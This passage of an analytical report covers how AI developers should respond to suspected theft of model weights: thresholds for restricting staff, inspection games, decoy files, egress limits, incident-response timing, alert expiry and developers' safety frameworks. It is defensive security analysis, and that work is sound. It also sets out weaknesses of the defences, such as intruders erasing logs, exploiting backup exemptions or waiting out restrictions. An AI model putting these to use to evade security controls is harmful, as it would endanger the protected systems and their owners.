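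| | One person | A team of 20 | All 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Somewhat longer, because someone has to check which jobs will stop | About an hour |
| Secrecy | Poor, since the suspect can compare notes with colleagues | Better, though the team will wonder why | The suspect can't tell who is under suspicion, but everyone knows something is wrong |
| Cost per day | 1 unit | 20 units | 200 units |
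| Fairness | One possibly innocent person bears all of it | At least 19 people lose work because of a colleague | Nobody is singled out, but almost everyone affected has done nothing |

How far to widen the restriction depends on how sure the company is that it has the right person. Suppose the company believes there is a 31 percent chance that a theft is under way, as it did after one alert and an independent report. If there is a thief, narrowing their access lowers the chance of a 10,000-unit loss by 30 percentage points, so a restriction that covers the thief is worth 0.31 × 0.30 × 10,000 = 930 units. Suppose also that any thief has an 80 percent chance of being the suspected engineer, a 15 percent chance of being someone else on the team, and a 5 percent chance of being one of the other 180 people.

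Restricting the engineer gains 744 units and loses 1. Restricting the rest of the team gains another 140 units and loses 19. Restricting everyone else gains only 47 and loses 180, so the company should stop at the team. It should restrict all 200 people only if the chance that the thief is outside the team is above about 19 percent (180/930). The chance may well be that high if the company has seen an odd transfer but can't connect it to any account.

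At OpenAI, a narrow restriction might have been hard to design. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story, reports that Alfozan used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing. A tool like that can search many teams' files, so removing one person from one team's folder may do little to limit their access. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access. Such controls would also make it easier to restrict one person without affecting anyone else.

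A company can make individual restrictions less revealing by pausing some people's access at random every month for a routine review. Suppose a guilty employee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company suspects them. If the company only ever pauses suspects, a pause removes all doubt. If it also pauses a random 20 percent of staff each month, the employee should apply Bayes' rule:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36

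With these reviews in place, a pause raises the employee's estimate to only 36 percent. If each pause lasts a day, the reviews cost about 40 units a month. Because the reviews are real, managers do not have to invent a cover story that would damage trust when it came out.

### How often must a company inspect?

Random reviews can also deter theft. The standard model is the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to steal and the employer decides whether to look. Say the employee gains G if nobody notices, loses P if caught, and faces an inspection with probability p. Stealing has a positive expected value as long as

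(1 − p) × G > p × P

The employee is therefore deterred once p exceeds G / (G + P). If P is nine times G, the company needs to inspect only slightly more than 10 percent of the time.

The nightly check in the previous section followed the same formula, but employees usually have more to lose than that thief did. The charge against Alfozan carries up to five years in prison, and each of Ding's espionage counts carries up to 15. Even if never prosecuted, an engineer fired for stealing may never get a similar job.

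Employees are harder to deter if they expect inspections to miss thefts or expect to escape punishment when caught. If inspections find only half of thefts, the company has to inspect on 20 percent of occasions instead of 10. If they find fewer than one in ten, even constant inspection isn't enough. An employee who expects to escape punishment half the time after being caught faces an effective P of 4.5 times G, which raises the required inspection rate to 18 percent.

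A suspect could realistically flee the country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* announced charges against three men for passing private information about Twitter's users to Saudi officials. A jury found one of the two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, had left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors cited his departure when they argued against bail for Alfozan.

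For somebody who doesn't fear punishment, P is zero and the formula gives 100 percent. This could describe a person who acts from conviction or who already has a safe place to go. If a foreign service is threatening an employee's family, the employee may fear prison but fear refusing even more, which makes G very large. Deterrence will not work on these people, so the company has to rely on controls that physically prevent one person from copying the weights, such as two-person approval and egress limits.

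### Audit games

A company usually has several things to protect and too few investigators to check them all. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this problem. One of its motivating examples is a hospital checking whether staff look at patients' records without a reason. In the model, the employer announces how likely it is to audit each target and how severe the punishment will be, and the employee then picks the most attractive target. The employer sets the audit probabilities and the punishment to get the best outcome for itself, given how the employee will respond.

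Suppose a developer can thoroughly audit one system a night. To deter theft from each system, it needs to audit that system with the probability given by the inspection game.

| System | Insider's gain | Audit probability needed if P is 900 | If P is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | 300 | 25% | 75% |
| Code repository | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Research notes | 50 | 5% | 33% |
| Total | | 40% | 158% |

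With the larger penalty, the investigators can protect all three systems and still have 60 percent of their nights free. Protecting all three with the smaller penalty would take more than one audit a night, so at least one system stays attractive to a thief. If they audit only the weights, the insider will target the code instead.

The best policy may be a moderate penalty and more audits once the harm from severe penalties is counted, although the table alone might suggest threatening the harshest penalty possible. Harsh punishments make the workplace unpleasant for everybody, and some will fall on people who made an honest mistake. Blocki and colleagues therefore treat a more severe penalty as a greater loss to the employer.

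### Are people who resign more likely to steal?

Companies would prefer to inspect the people most likely to steal, but they need a way to identify them. The best-known research on this comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected insider cases for more than two decades. It found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. CERT therefore advised employers to review what a departing employee had copied or emailed in that period.

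A review of the 30 days before Ding's resignation on 26 December 2023 would have included his uploads of 2 December but missed the much larger series that ended in May. A 30-day review is a sensible first look, but if it finds anything suspicious, the company should search all the records it still has.

CERT's sample has serious limits. It includes only insiders who were caught, and often prosecuted, so it leaves out thieves who stayed undetected. Employers tend to look hardest at people who are leaving, which would make theft near a resignation seem more common than it is. Because the sample covers only thieves, it also can't show how many honest employees resign. And a spy whom a foreign intelligence service wants to keep in place has a good reason not to resign.

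Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 500 leave each year, and two a year steal something important just before leaving. Then 0.4 percent of leavers are thieves, which is ten times the rate for the whole staff, but 498 of the 500 are innocent. In the earlier examples, tighter checks became worthwhile at 0.25 percent and narrowed access at 6.7 percent. So when someone who works with the weights resigns, that alone can justify reviewing recent copying and requiring a second approval for new copies, but not much more.

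Other supposed warning signs, such as job offers, foreign travel and encrypted messages, are also common among innocent employees. A sign is useful only if it is much more common among thieves than among their colleagues, and nobody has published that comparison for employees of AI companies.

### False accusation and suspicion by nationality

Restricting an innocent person does harm, and colleagues may remember the suspension long after the company has cleared that person. If the company believes there is a 31 percent chance that a theft happened, and an 80 percent chance that it has the right suspect if one did, the engineer in the earlier example has only about a 25 percent chance of being guilty. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, either someone else is responsible or no theft happened.

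A short pause in access does not mean the company has found someone guilty, and pausing people routinely can make it feel less like an accusation. The low thresholds in this report apply to such pauses because they do little harm and are easy to reverse. The thresholds should not be used for dismissals, which do much more harm to an innocent person and protect the weights no better than a suspension. Before dismissing anyone, the company should let them explain, and should have evidence that a second investigator can check. OpenAI has credited its AI models with identifying the employee who planted the recorder, but Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed what the models did. A defence lawyer could test camera footage much more easily than the models' identification of a suspect.

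Nationality is an even more contentious basis for suspicion. After Alfozan's arrest, the US director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats, while Alfozan's lawyer asked people not to make assumptions because his client is Saudi. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022, after critics argued that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. A month earlier, prosecutors had dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor.

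Restricting all employees from a particular country would mostly wrong innocent people, even if some governments are more likely than others to want a model and may be able to pressure their own citizens more easily. If employees from one country were three times as likely to steal as the 0.04 percent average in the example above, about one in 1,000 of them would steal in a given year, and a company that restricted all 1,000 would wrong the other 999. A capable intelligence service would also respond to the restriction by recruiting someone else, through bribery or extortion if necessary.

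Specific conduct is a better guide, and it applies to employees of any nationality. Prosecutors opposing bail for Alfozan cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. An approach from a foreign government is relevant to security, though accepting a job abroad is legal and common. A developer could ask all staff who work with weights to report such approaches, and support those who do rather than punish them.

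### Safety researchers under suspicion

Leak investigations can also catch people trying to raise safety concerns. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. A week before the dismissals, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear.

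OpenAI said it had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling anything. They say they were never told in writing what information was at issue, and that they had warned internally about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. In an open letter that Freedom Bunker quotes, they wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. The disappearing messages are weak evidence because people use them to protect their privacy as well as to leak secrets.

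Anthropic shares OpenAI's concern about designs. It has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but its employees may not share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. A developer can't reasonably let each researcher decide which secrets to pass on, even if the researcher has good reasons. An outside expert's laptop may also be much easier to break into than the developer's network.

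A researcher reporting a danger and an insider leaking secrets can leave similar traces, such as contact with outsiders, unusual interest in sensitive projects and a preference for private messages. If security staff treat these as suspicious, they will repeatedly flag safety researchers. An approved way to report concerns to an outside body would help distinguish the two groups, since anyone who used it would not need private channels. OpenAI has run a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. An AI company could also give anyone it restricts or dismisses a written reason, and have the decision reviewed by someone who does not report to the executives the employee has criticised.

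Developers also have a practical reason to be careful when investigating employees. NDTV reports that OpenAI employees warned their leaders for years that outsiders could easily obtain the company's secrets. Employees who expect their phones to be searched after a complaint are less likely to give such warnings, or to mention that a colleague has been copying files at odd hours.

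## Should a developer act at once or keep watching, and when should it relax?

OpenAI got some of its strongest evidence against Alfozan because it did not shut him out on the day it found the recorder. A developer that suspects an outside intruder can similarly choose between restricting access immediately and watching longer to learn how the intruder got in and what else they control. Security agencies often recommend watching first, but they wrote that advice for computer networks in general, not for systems holding one file whose loss would be permanent.

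### The case for watching first

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020, also known as AA20-245A) is a joint advisory from the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of the common mistakes it lists in responding to a break-in are restrictions imposed too early.

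If a company resets one stolen password, an intruder who has several will log in with another or create a new account. If it blocks the server that the intruder's program connects to, the intruder can easily switch to another, and the company loses the one connection it knew to watch. Cleaning an infected machine too soon destroys whatever was in its memory, which may include the only trace of a program the intruder never saved to disk. An intruder who notices any of this may hide their tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

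CISA has since moved its U.S. notice of the advisory (CISA, 2020) to an archive of possibly outdated material, but the central advice is still current. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), another joint advisory, recommends that victims learn the full extent of the intruders' access where possible, then remove all of it at the same time. It also warns that these intruders break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them, so an email with the subject line "suspected weight theft" could alert them. Neither advisory gives figures for how often a partial response alerts an intruder, so the advice rests on the agencies' experience.

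### The case for acting at once

Watching also gives the thief more time. NIST, the US standards agency, asks responders in its current guidance to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, SP 800-61 revision 3). Some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where responders can monitor what the attacker does. NIST tells them to consult their lawyers first and warns that the delay "can be dangerous", because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems. The danger is greater with model weights, because the thief may need only an extra hour to finish the copy.

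The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, watched an intruder in 2014 and still lost its most sensitive files. In March it learned that someone had taken technical documents about its network. OPM and the government's computer emergency team then monitored the intruder for about two months. The Register (2016) reports that they acted once the intruder had installed a keylogger, a program that records typing, on machines whose users had access to sensitive servers. On 27 May they shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines in an operation they called the Big Bang. CBS News quotes OPM's Jeff Wagner as saying that by then "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone".

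But a second intruder had logged in on 7 May with an OPM contractor's credentials, installed malicious software and created another way in (Krebs on Security, 2016). The Big Bang missed this intruder, who went on to steal security clearance files, personnel files and fingerprints. Nobody detected the theft until April 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) puts the number of Americans affected in the millions.

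The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, argued that OPM should have secured its data and "pulled the plug" in March 2014, according to Dark Reading. Removing the first intruder in March would probably not have stopped the second, who arrived in May with a valid password, but better protection for the files might have. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. The investigators concluded that also requiring an identity card could have significantly delayed or reduced the theft.

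A developer can decide separately how to protect the weights and when to remove the intruder. For example, it could restrict access to the weights today and spend the next three days tracing the intruder through the rest of the network.

### When is watching worth the risk?

Suppose the team has found one entry point and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of another. Three days of searching would cut the chance of a missed entry point to 10 percent. Assume, pessimistically, that an intruder who keeps any way in eventually gets the weights. If h is the chance of a missed entry point now, h′ is that chance after the search, and r is the chance that the theft finishes during the search, then watching is better when

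r + (1 − r) × h′ < h

With these numbers, the team should keep watching if r is below about 44 percent. The next table gives r for a transfer that is equally likely to be at any point in its progress when the search begins.

| Egress limit | Chance that a full 3.6-terabyte copy finishes within three days | Chance for a copy compressed 14-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day | 83% | 100% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 8% | 100% |
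| 10 gigabytes a day | 0.8% | 12% |

The developer usually won't know which copy the thief is sending, so it should plan for the compressed one. On that assumption, it has time to keep watching only at the lowest limit, which is realistic for a research network but not for machines that answer customers.

If the team is confident that it knows every entry point, h is close to zero and there is little to gain from watching. The formula also assumes that the team can watch safely. But an intruder who can erase the logs can hide the theft, one who can read the responders' messages can follow the search, and one who can carry out a disk can bypass the egress limit.

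### Restricting quietly, then removing everything

The NSA's summary of the 2025 advisory tells defenders to understand all of the intruders' access before taking "visible" measures, which doesn't rule out taking quiet ones sooner. AA20-245A suggests that a company that doesn't want to alert an attacker can reduce an account's privileges instead of closing it.

The team should first preserve evidence by copying the logs and memory of affected machines to a separate system and turning off any automatic deletion of old logs. It should also move its discussions to phones or a service outside the company network. Nobody should visit or test the intruder's server, because its operator may be watching for connections from the victim.

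Next, the team lowers the egress limit for the whole affected network, so that the change doesn't single out one account. The intruder may notice slower transfers, but congestion can also cause them. The limit still works if the intruder guesses the reason, whereas resetting one password does little against someone who has several passwords. The tighter stage 1 checks end the suspicious session, which an intruder would notice immediately. A quieter version leaves the session open and removes only its permission to copy weights.

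A developer can then use decoy files to test whether the intruder is looking for weights. A decoy has a convincing name and size and sits where a thief would look, but nobody needs to open it for work. It could contain an untrained network with a published design, which would take a thief time to copy and reveal nothing secret. Nelson and colleagues mention deception technology only briefly, as a source of information about the attacker's behaviour, but its value as evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose an intruder looking for weights would open the decoy on three days in ten, and an honest employee would open it by mistake on one day in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 3,000, so if a single alert had raised the developer's belief that such an intruder is present to 8.3 percent, one opening would raise it to over 99 percent. A day without an opening would lower it from 8.3 percent only to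 6 percent.

Backup and search programs open every file, so the company has to exempt them from the decoy alarm. An intruder who takes over the backup system could then read the decoys without setting off the alarm. Employees who help place decoys also know to avoid them, so decoys are more useful against outsiders than against a member of the security team.

While the decoys are in place, the team maps the intruder's access. It searches other machines for the signs it found on the first one, such as a program, a server address or unusual login times. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who search only the machines they know about may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere.

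A developer can estimate how many entry points a search has missed by using a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds four entry points, the other finds three, and two appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's four, so its three are probably about half of the total, which would be six. Together the teams have found five, so one is probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because a well-hidden entry point is hard for both teams to find.

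The company then removes everything in one operation. It closes the outside links first so that the intruder can't respond, then disables the accounts, replaces the credentials and rebuilds the affected machines. On a Windows network, one account signs the tickets that prove who has logged in, and anyone with its password can forge them. AA20-245A says to reset that password twice, because the system stores the previous one. A team that reset it only once could replace every employee's password and still leave the intruder able to log in.

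### A worked timeline

In a hypothetical case, another company warns a developer on Tuesday morning that a spy group's server has been exchanging small amounts of data with one of the developer's research machines. The machine can't read the weights, but an administrator who sometimes logs in to it can. Traffic logs show no large transfers so far.

| Time | What the team does | What would make it isolate the weights immediately |
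|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Copies logs and the machine's memory, and moves its discussion to phones | A large transfer in progress, or missing logs from the weight storage |
| Tuesday 09:30 | Lowers the research network's egress limit from 1 terabyte to 10 gigabytes a day, and removes the administrator's permission to copy weights alone | Unexplained traffic that rises to the new limit and stays there |
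| Tuesday 12:00 | Places decoy weight files and a decoy password | Someone opens a decoy or tries the password |
| Tuesday to Thursday | Searches other machines and finds a second entry point, through a supplier's account | A keylogger on the computer of anyone who can read weights, or signs that the intruder is deleting logs or reading the team's messages |
| Friday 02:00 | Closes the research network's outside links, removes both entry points, replaces credentials and starts rebuilding machines | A program on a machine outside the research network that tries to reach the same server |
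| Friday 14:00 | Reopens links to the rebuilt machines, with access still narrowed (stage 2) | A successful login with a cancelled credential |
| The following Friday | Reviews whether to return to tighter checks (stage 1) | Any new entry point |

In the 64 hours between the lowering of the limit on Tuesday and the intruder's removal on Friday, the intruder could send out at most 27 gigabytes, about a tenth of a copy compressed 14-fold. The old limit would have allowed ten complete compressed copies in that time.

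The engineer on duty needs authority to isolate the weights as soon as one of these events happens, because a team that has spent three days watching an intruder may be reluctant to end the investigation early.

### Why lift a restriction at a lower belief?

In the earlier example, isolating the weights for a day cost 2,000 units and became worthwhile at a belief of 80 percent. It would be a mistake to lift the isolation as soon as the belief fell to 79 percent. Suppose 1,500 of those units come from stopping and restarting jobs, and only 500 from the day's lost work. Once the jobs have stopped, the company has to restart them whether it does so today or tomorrow, so another day of isolation costs only 500 units. The threshold for continuing is therefore

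500 / (0.25 × 10,000) = 20 percent

The company should isolate at 80 percent and reopen below 20 percent. In between, it should leave things as they are.

The gap between the two thresholds also stops the company from switching back and forth. If the belief on five consecutive days is 82, 76, 83, 74 and 81 percent, a company with a single threshold of 80 percent isolates three times, loses 6,000 units in total, and leaves its weights exposed on the other two days. A company with two thresholds stays isolated throughout and loses 4,000 units.

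The same reasoning applies to narrowed access, which cost 200 units a day and became worthwhile at 6.7 percent. If half of that cost comes from changing permissions and credentials, the company should lift the restriction at about 3.3 percent.

### What counts as evidence that an intruder has gone?

Quiet logs after a restriction are weak evidence that the intruder is gone, because the intruder may have noticed the restriction and paused. Suppose a company removes an intruder's access but still sees a 90 percent chance that the intruder is inside, and seven quiet days follow. If an intruder who was still inside would appear in the logs on half of all days, that chance falls to 7 percent and the company can lift the restriction. If the intruder is cautious and would appear on only one day in 50, the chance is still 89 percent.

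Direct checks are more informative. The company should be able to explain how the intruder got in and confirm that the same method no longer works. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and checking the restored systems before using them again. They also say the company may need to replace the hardware of every compromised machine when a highly sophisticated attacker's methods are only partly known.

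If someone tries a cancelled password and fails, that entry point is closed, but somebody still wants to get in, so the company should keep watching.

OPM was confident that the Big Bang had removed the first intruder's foothold, but it wrongly took this as evidence that the network was safe. A developer's final search should therefore look for any intruder, not only the known one. People who did not take part in the original investigation should carry out the search, since they are less likely to repeat its assumptions. They should also check whether a copy of the weights has already left the network.

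### Expiry dates and the colour-coded alerts

A restriction can easily outlast the reason for it, since the person who lifts it will get the blame if something goes wrong. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that the company must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution.

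The US government's terrorism alerts had no such limits. From 2002 to 2011, the Homeland Security Advisory System rated the threat on a scale of five colours from green to red. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the level "more easily moves up than comes down", according to the text published by Security Debrief. It proposed returning any raised alert to the normal level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the meeting that approved the report, where the task force's co-chair, William Webster, said the burden should fall on those who wanted to keep the alert.

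GAO's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives dates for three national orange alerts in 2003 and early 2004, which lasted 30, 10 and 19 days. Under the 15-day rule, officials would have had to justify extending two of them. By April 2011, the level had been orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years, according to The Washington Times (2011). The City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* explains that the replacement system gave each alert an end date, which officials could extend if they received new information.

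An AI company should be more careful about automatic expiry, because a thief who learns that restrictions end after 15 days can wait until then. Tighter checks and narrowed access could lapse unless somebody renews them with a written reason. Isolation should continue until a named person ends it, and should be reviewed at least daily. A company losing research time will be under strong pressure to reopen, so the burden of proof at that stage should fall on those who want to lift the restriction.

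### What long alerts do to people

People responded less to the terrorism alerts over time. Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) describes how police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert in September 2002 but took no such measures during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time but not afterward, because the warnings were not specific enough. In polls from 2003, 57 percent of Americans thought the system provided useful information, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of it.

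GAO found that the extra spending federal agencies reported was generally under 1 percent of their homeland security funding, though the figures were imprecise. Shapiro and Cohen blame the loss of confidence in the alerts more than the expense, but they add that a lack of funding also discouraged local officials. In July 2005, for example, the government raised the alert for public transport after the London bombings without specific information about a threat to the United States, then lowered it a month later because it had no such information. A developer can avoid this by writing down, when it imposes a restriction, what evidence justified it and what would end it.

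A high normal level also leaves less room to respond to new threats. In February 2003, the government lowered the alert from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. A developer that kept access narrowed all year would have a similar problem, because its only remaining response to a new alert would be isolation.

Successful restrictions can look unnecessary, too. Shapiro and Cohen note that people can see whether a storm arrives after a weather warning, but that a successful terrorism alert may be followed by no attack. If tighter checks persuade a thief to give up, the developer's staff will see only a week of extra approvals. The 2009 task force recommended telling the public what had happened after each alert, and a developer could do the same for its staff once it is safe.

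Software enforces most restrictions on weights, so employees can't ignore them, and fatigue would show up differently than it did among the public. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Researchers who have waited weeks for access may keep private copies of files to avoid asking again, which gives a thief more places to steal from.

Security staff get tired as well. NCSC (2022), the British government's cyber security agency, warned during the war in Ukraine that long periods of intense pressure raise the risk of burnout and may lead to unsafe behaviour and errors. Staffing one monitoring post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Two people working 12-hour shifts can cover it, but each works 84 hours a week. They may manage that for the three days of the invented case, but probably not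 for a three-month restriction.

NCSC's *Actions to take when the cyber threat is heightened* treats heightened alert as a "temporary boost to defences". For longer periods, the agency distinguishes an acute phase, when an organisation strengthens its defences, from a protracted phase, when it has to maintain them. *NCSC issues new guidance on long-term cyber resilience* gives advice for the protracted phase that includes reconsidering decisions made in the acute phase, spreading work evenly, making sure staff can take breaks and letting them make everyday decisions without extra approval. For example, a developer could safely let the engineer on duty renew tighter checks, but have someone more senior decide when to end isolation.

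The agency also expects that the threat may fall over time but is unlikely to return to its previous level, according to Business Wales. That is plausible for an AI company, since a group that has tried to steal its weights may try again with the next model. The company could permanently keep the measures that hardly disrupt anyone, such as decoy files and a lower egress limit on research networks, and end the approvals and access cuts that slow people down.

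## What have developers promised, and what does the law require?

Frontier developers publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, that describe how they will manage the most severe risks from their models and include promises about protecting the weights. Nearly all of these promises depend on what a model can do. Once it shows some dangerous ability, the company should protect it better. The thresholds in the earlier sections depended instead on evidence that a theft was under way. A company could keep every promise based on a model's abilities and still have no rule for responding to an alert about a possible theft.

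### Promises tied to capability

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It lists, for each of several capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

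Anthropic's recommendations for developers are more definite about protecting weights than its own plans are. Once models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic thinks developers should have security roughly at SL4, and that even a malicious chief executive shouldn't be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious research projects on security and an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including insiders. These logs would supply much of the evidence needed for a staged response, but the plan doesn't tie any restriction to a particular finding.

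Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument partly applies to weight security, because a thief who finds one company well defended may steal a similar model from another. But the first company has kept its own model, so the case for waiting for competitors is weaker for securing weights than for pausing development.

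The most detailed public comparison for other developers is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI. The table combines the paper's findings with Anthropic's current policy.

| Developer | What triggers stronger protection | What the company promises | Executive in charge of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | At least its present controls, with SL4 as a goal for the industry | Described in detail |
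| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Detailed measures and independent security audits at High, much less detail at Critical | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A recommended RAND security level for each | None described |
| Meta | Ability to make specific catastrophes possible | Access for only a few experts at the critical level, and a halt to development if safeguards fail | None described |
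| xAI | The company's judgment that a risk is "material and unjustifiable" | "Appropriate" security standards, and a possible temporary shutdown | None described |
| Microsoft | Capability levels | Specific measures for high-risk models | A related role mentioned |

xAI is the only developer whose trigger isn't mainly about capability, but it says only that it "may" shut a system down. SaferAI's researchers found that most companies use similar wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

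During a suspected theft, that uncertainty could use up most of the available time. The clearest public figures on speed are OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts and Anthropic's 90-minute response to the contractors' unauthorised access. These come from an operating rule and an incident, not from the frameworks.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

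Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, Microsoft with 18 and xAI with 16. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The researchers call protection against theft "containment" and score several parts of it separately, including the targets (how secure a model should be once it reaches a given capability) and the measures meant to achieve them. Meta scored 75 percent for its targets and 10 percent for its measures, while OpenAI scored 10 percent for its targets and 40 percent for its measures. An outsider can't easily check either company's commitment, because Meta sets a level of security without explaining how it will reach it, and OpenAI describes controls without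 stating how secure they need to make the model.

Google DeepMind scored 75 percent for its targets. It was one of only two companies to get any credit for stating them in measurable terms, which it did by referring to RAND's levels. Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74 percent, for nearly three pages of detail that included the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49 percent, Anthropic 40 and xAI zero.

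No company showed that its measures were enough to meet its targets. Amazon came closest, scoring 50 percent, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25 percent for it.

These scores rate published commitments, so they are weak evidence of how hard a model is to steal. A company may have excellent defences but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. It may also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 received the highest score for security targets, 90 percent. That connection is a reason to check the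 reasoning behind the score, though it doesn't make the score wrong. The researchers published their reasoning for every score.

### What has led companies to tighten security?

Anthropic began its largest known security effort after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, not after a suspected theft. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the security team reached this conclusion in early April because the company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using so many autonomous AI agents that ordinary monitoring couldn't keep up.

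Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security.

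Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a good example of deciding, when imposing a restriction, how it will end. It is less useful as a guide to how fast to act, because Anthropic was strengthening its defences over months and had no particular intruder to stop.

The delay to Anthropic's next model was also a precaution. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, chief executive Dario Amodei will extend the delay if he and his colleagues aren't satisfied with their progress by January. The company itself will therefore decide whether it has made enough progress.

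OpenAI's tightening of security in 2025 was closer to a response to an attack. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. It kept much of its technology on offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and required specific approval before any of its systems could connect to the internet. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees had to check that a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it in shared offices.

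None of these measures would stop distillation, but they make sense if OpenAI saw distillation as a sign that a rival might also try theft. The separation seems to have been incomplete, since Reuters' sources later said most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository.

### Where does security stand now?

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and ordinary insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026).

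The companies didn't directly challenge the ratings in their replies. Protothema reports that OpenAI called the security of its models one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and called this defense a matter of national security that requires companies and governments to cooperate.

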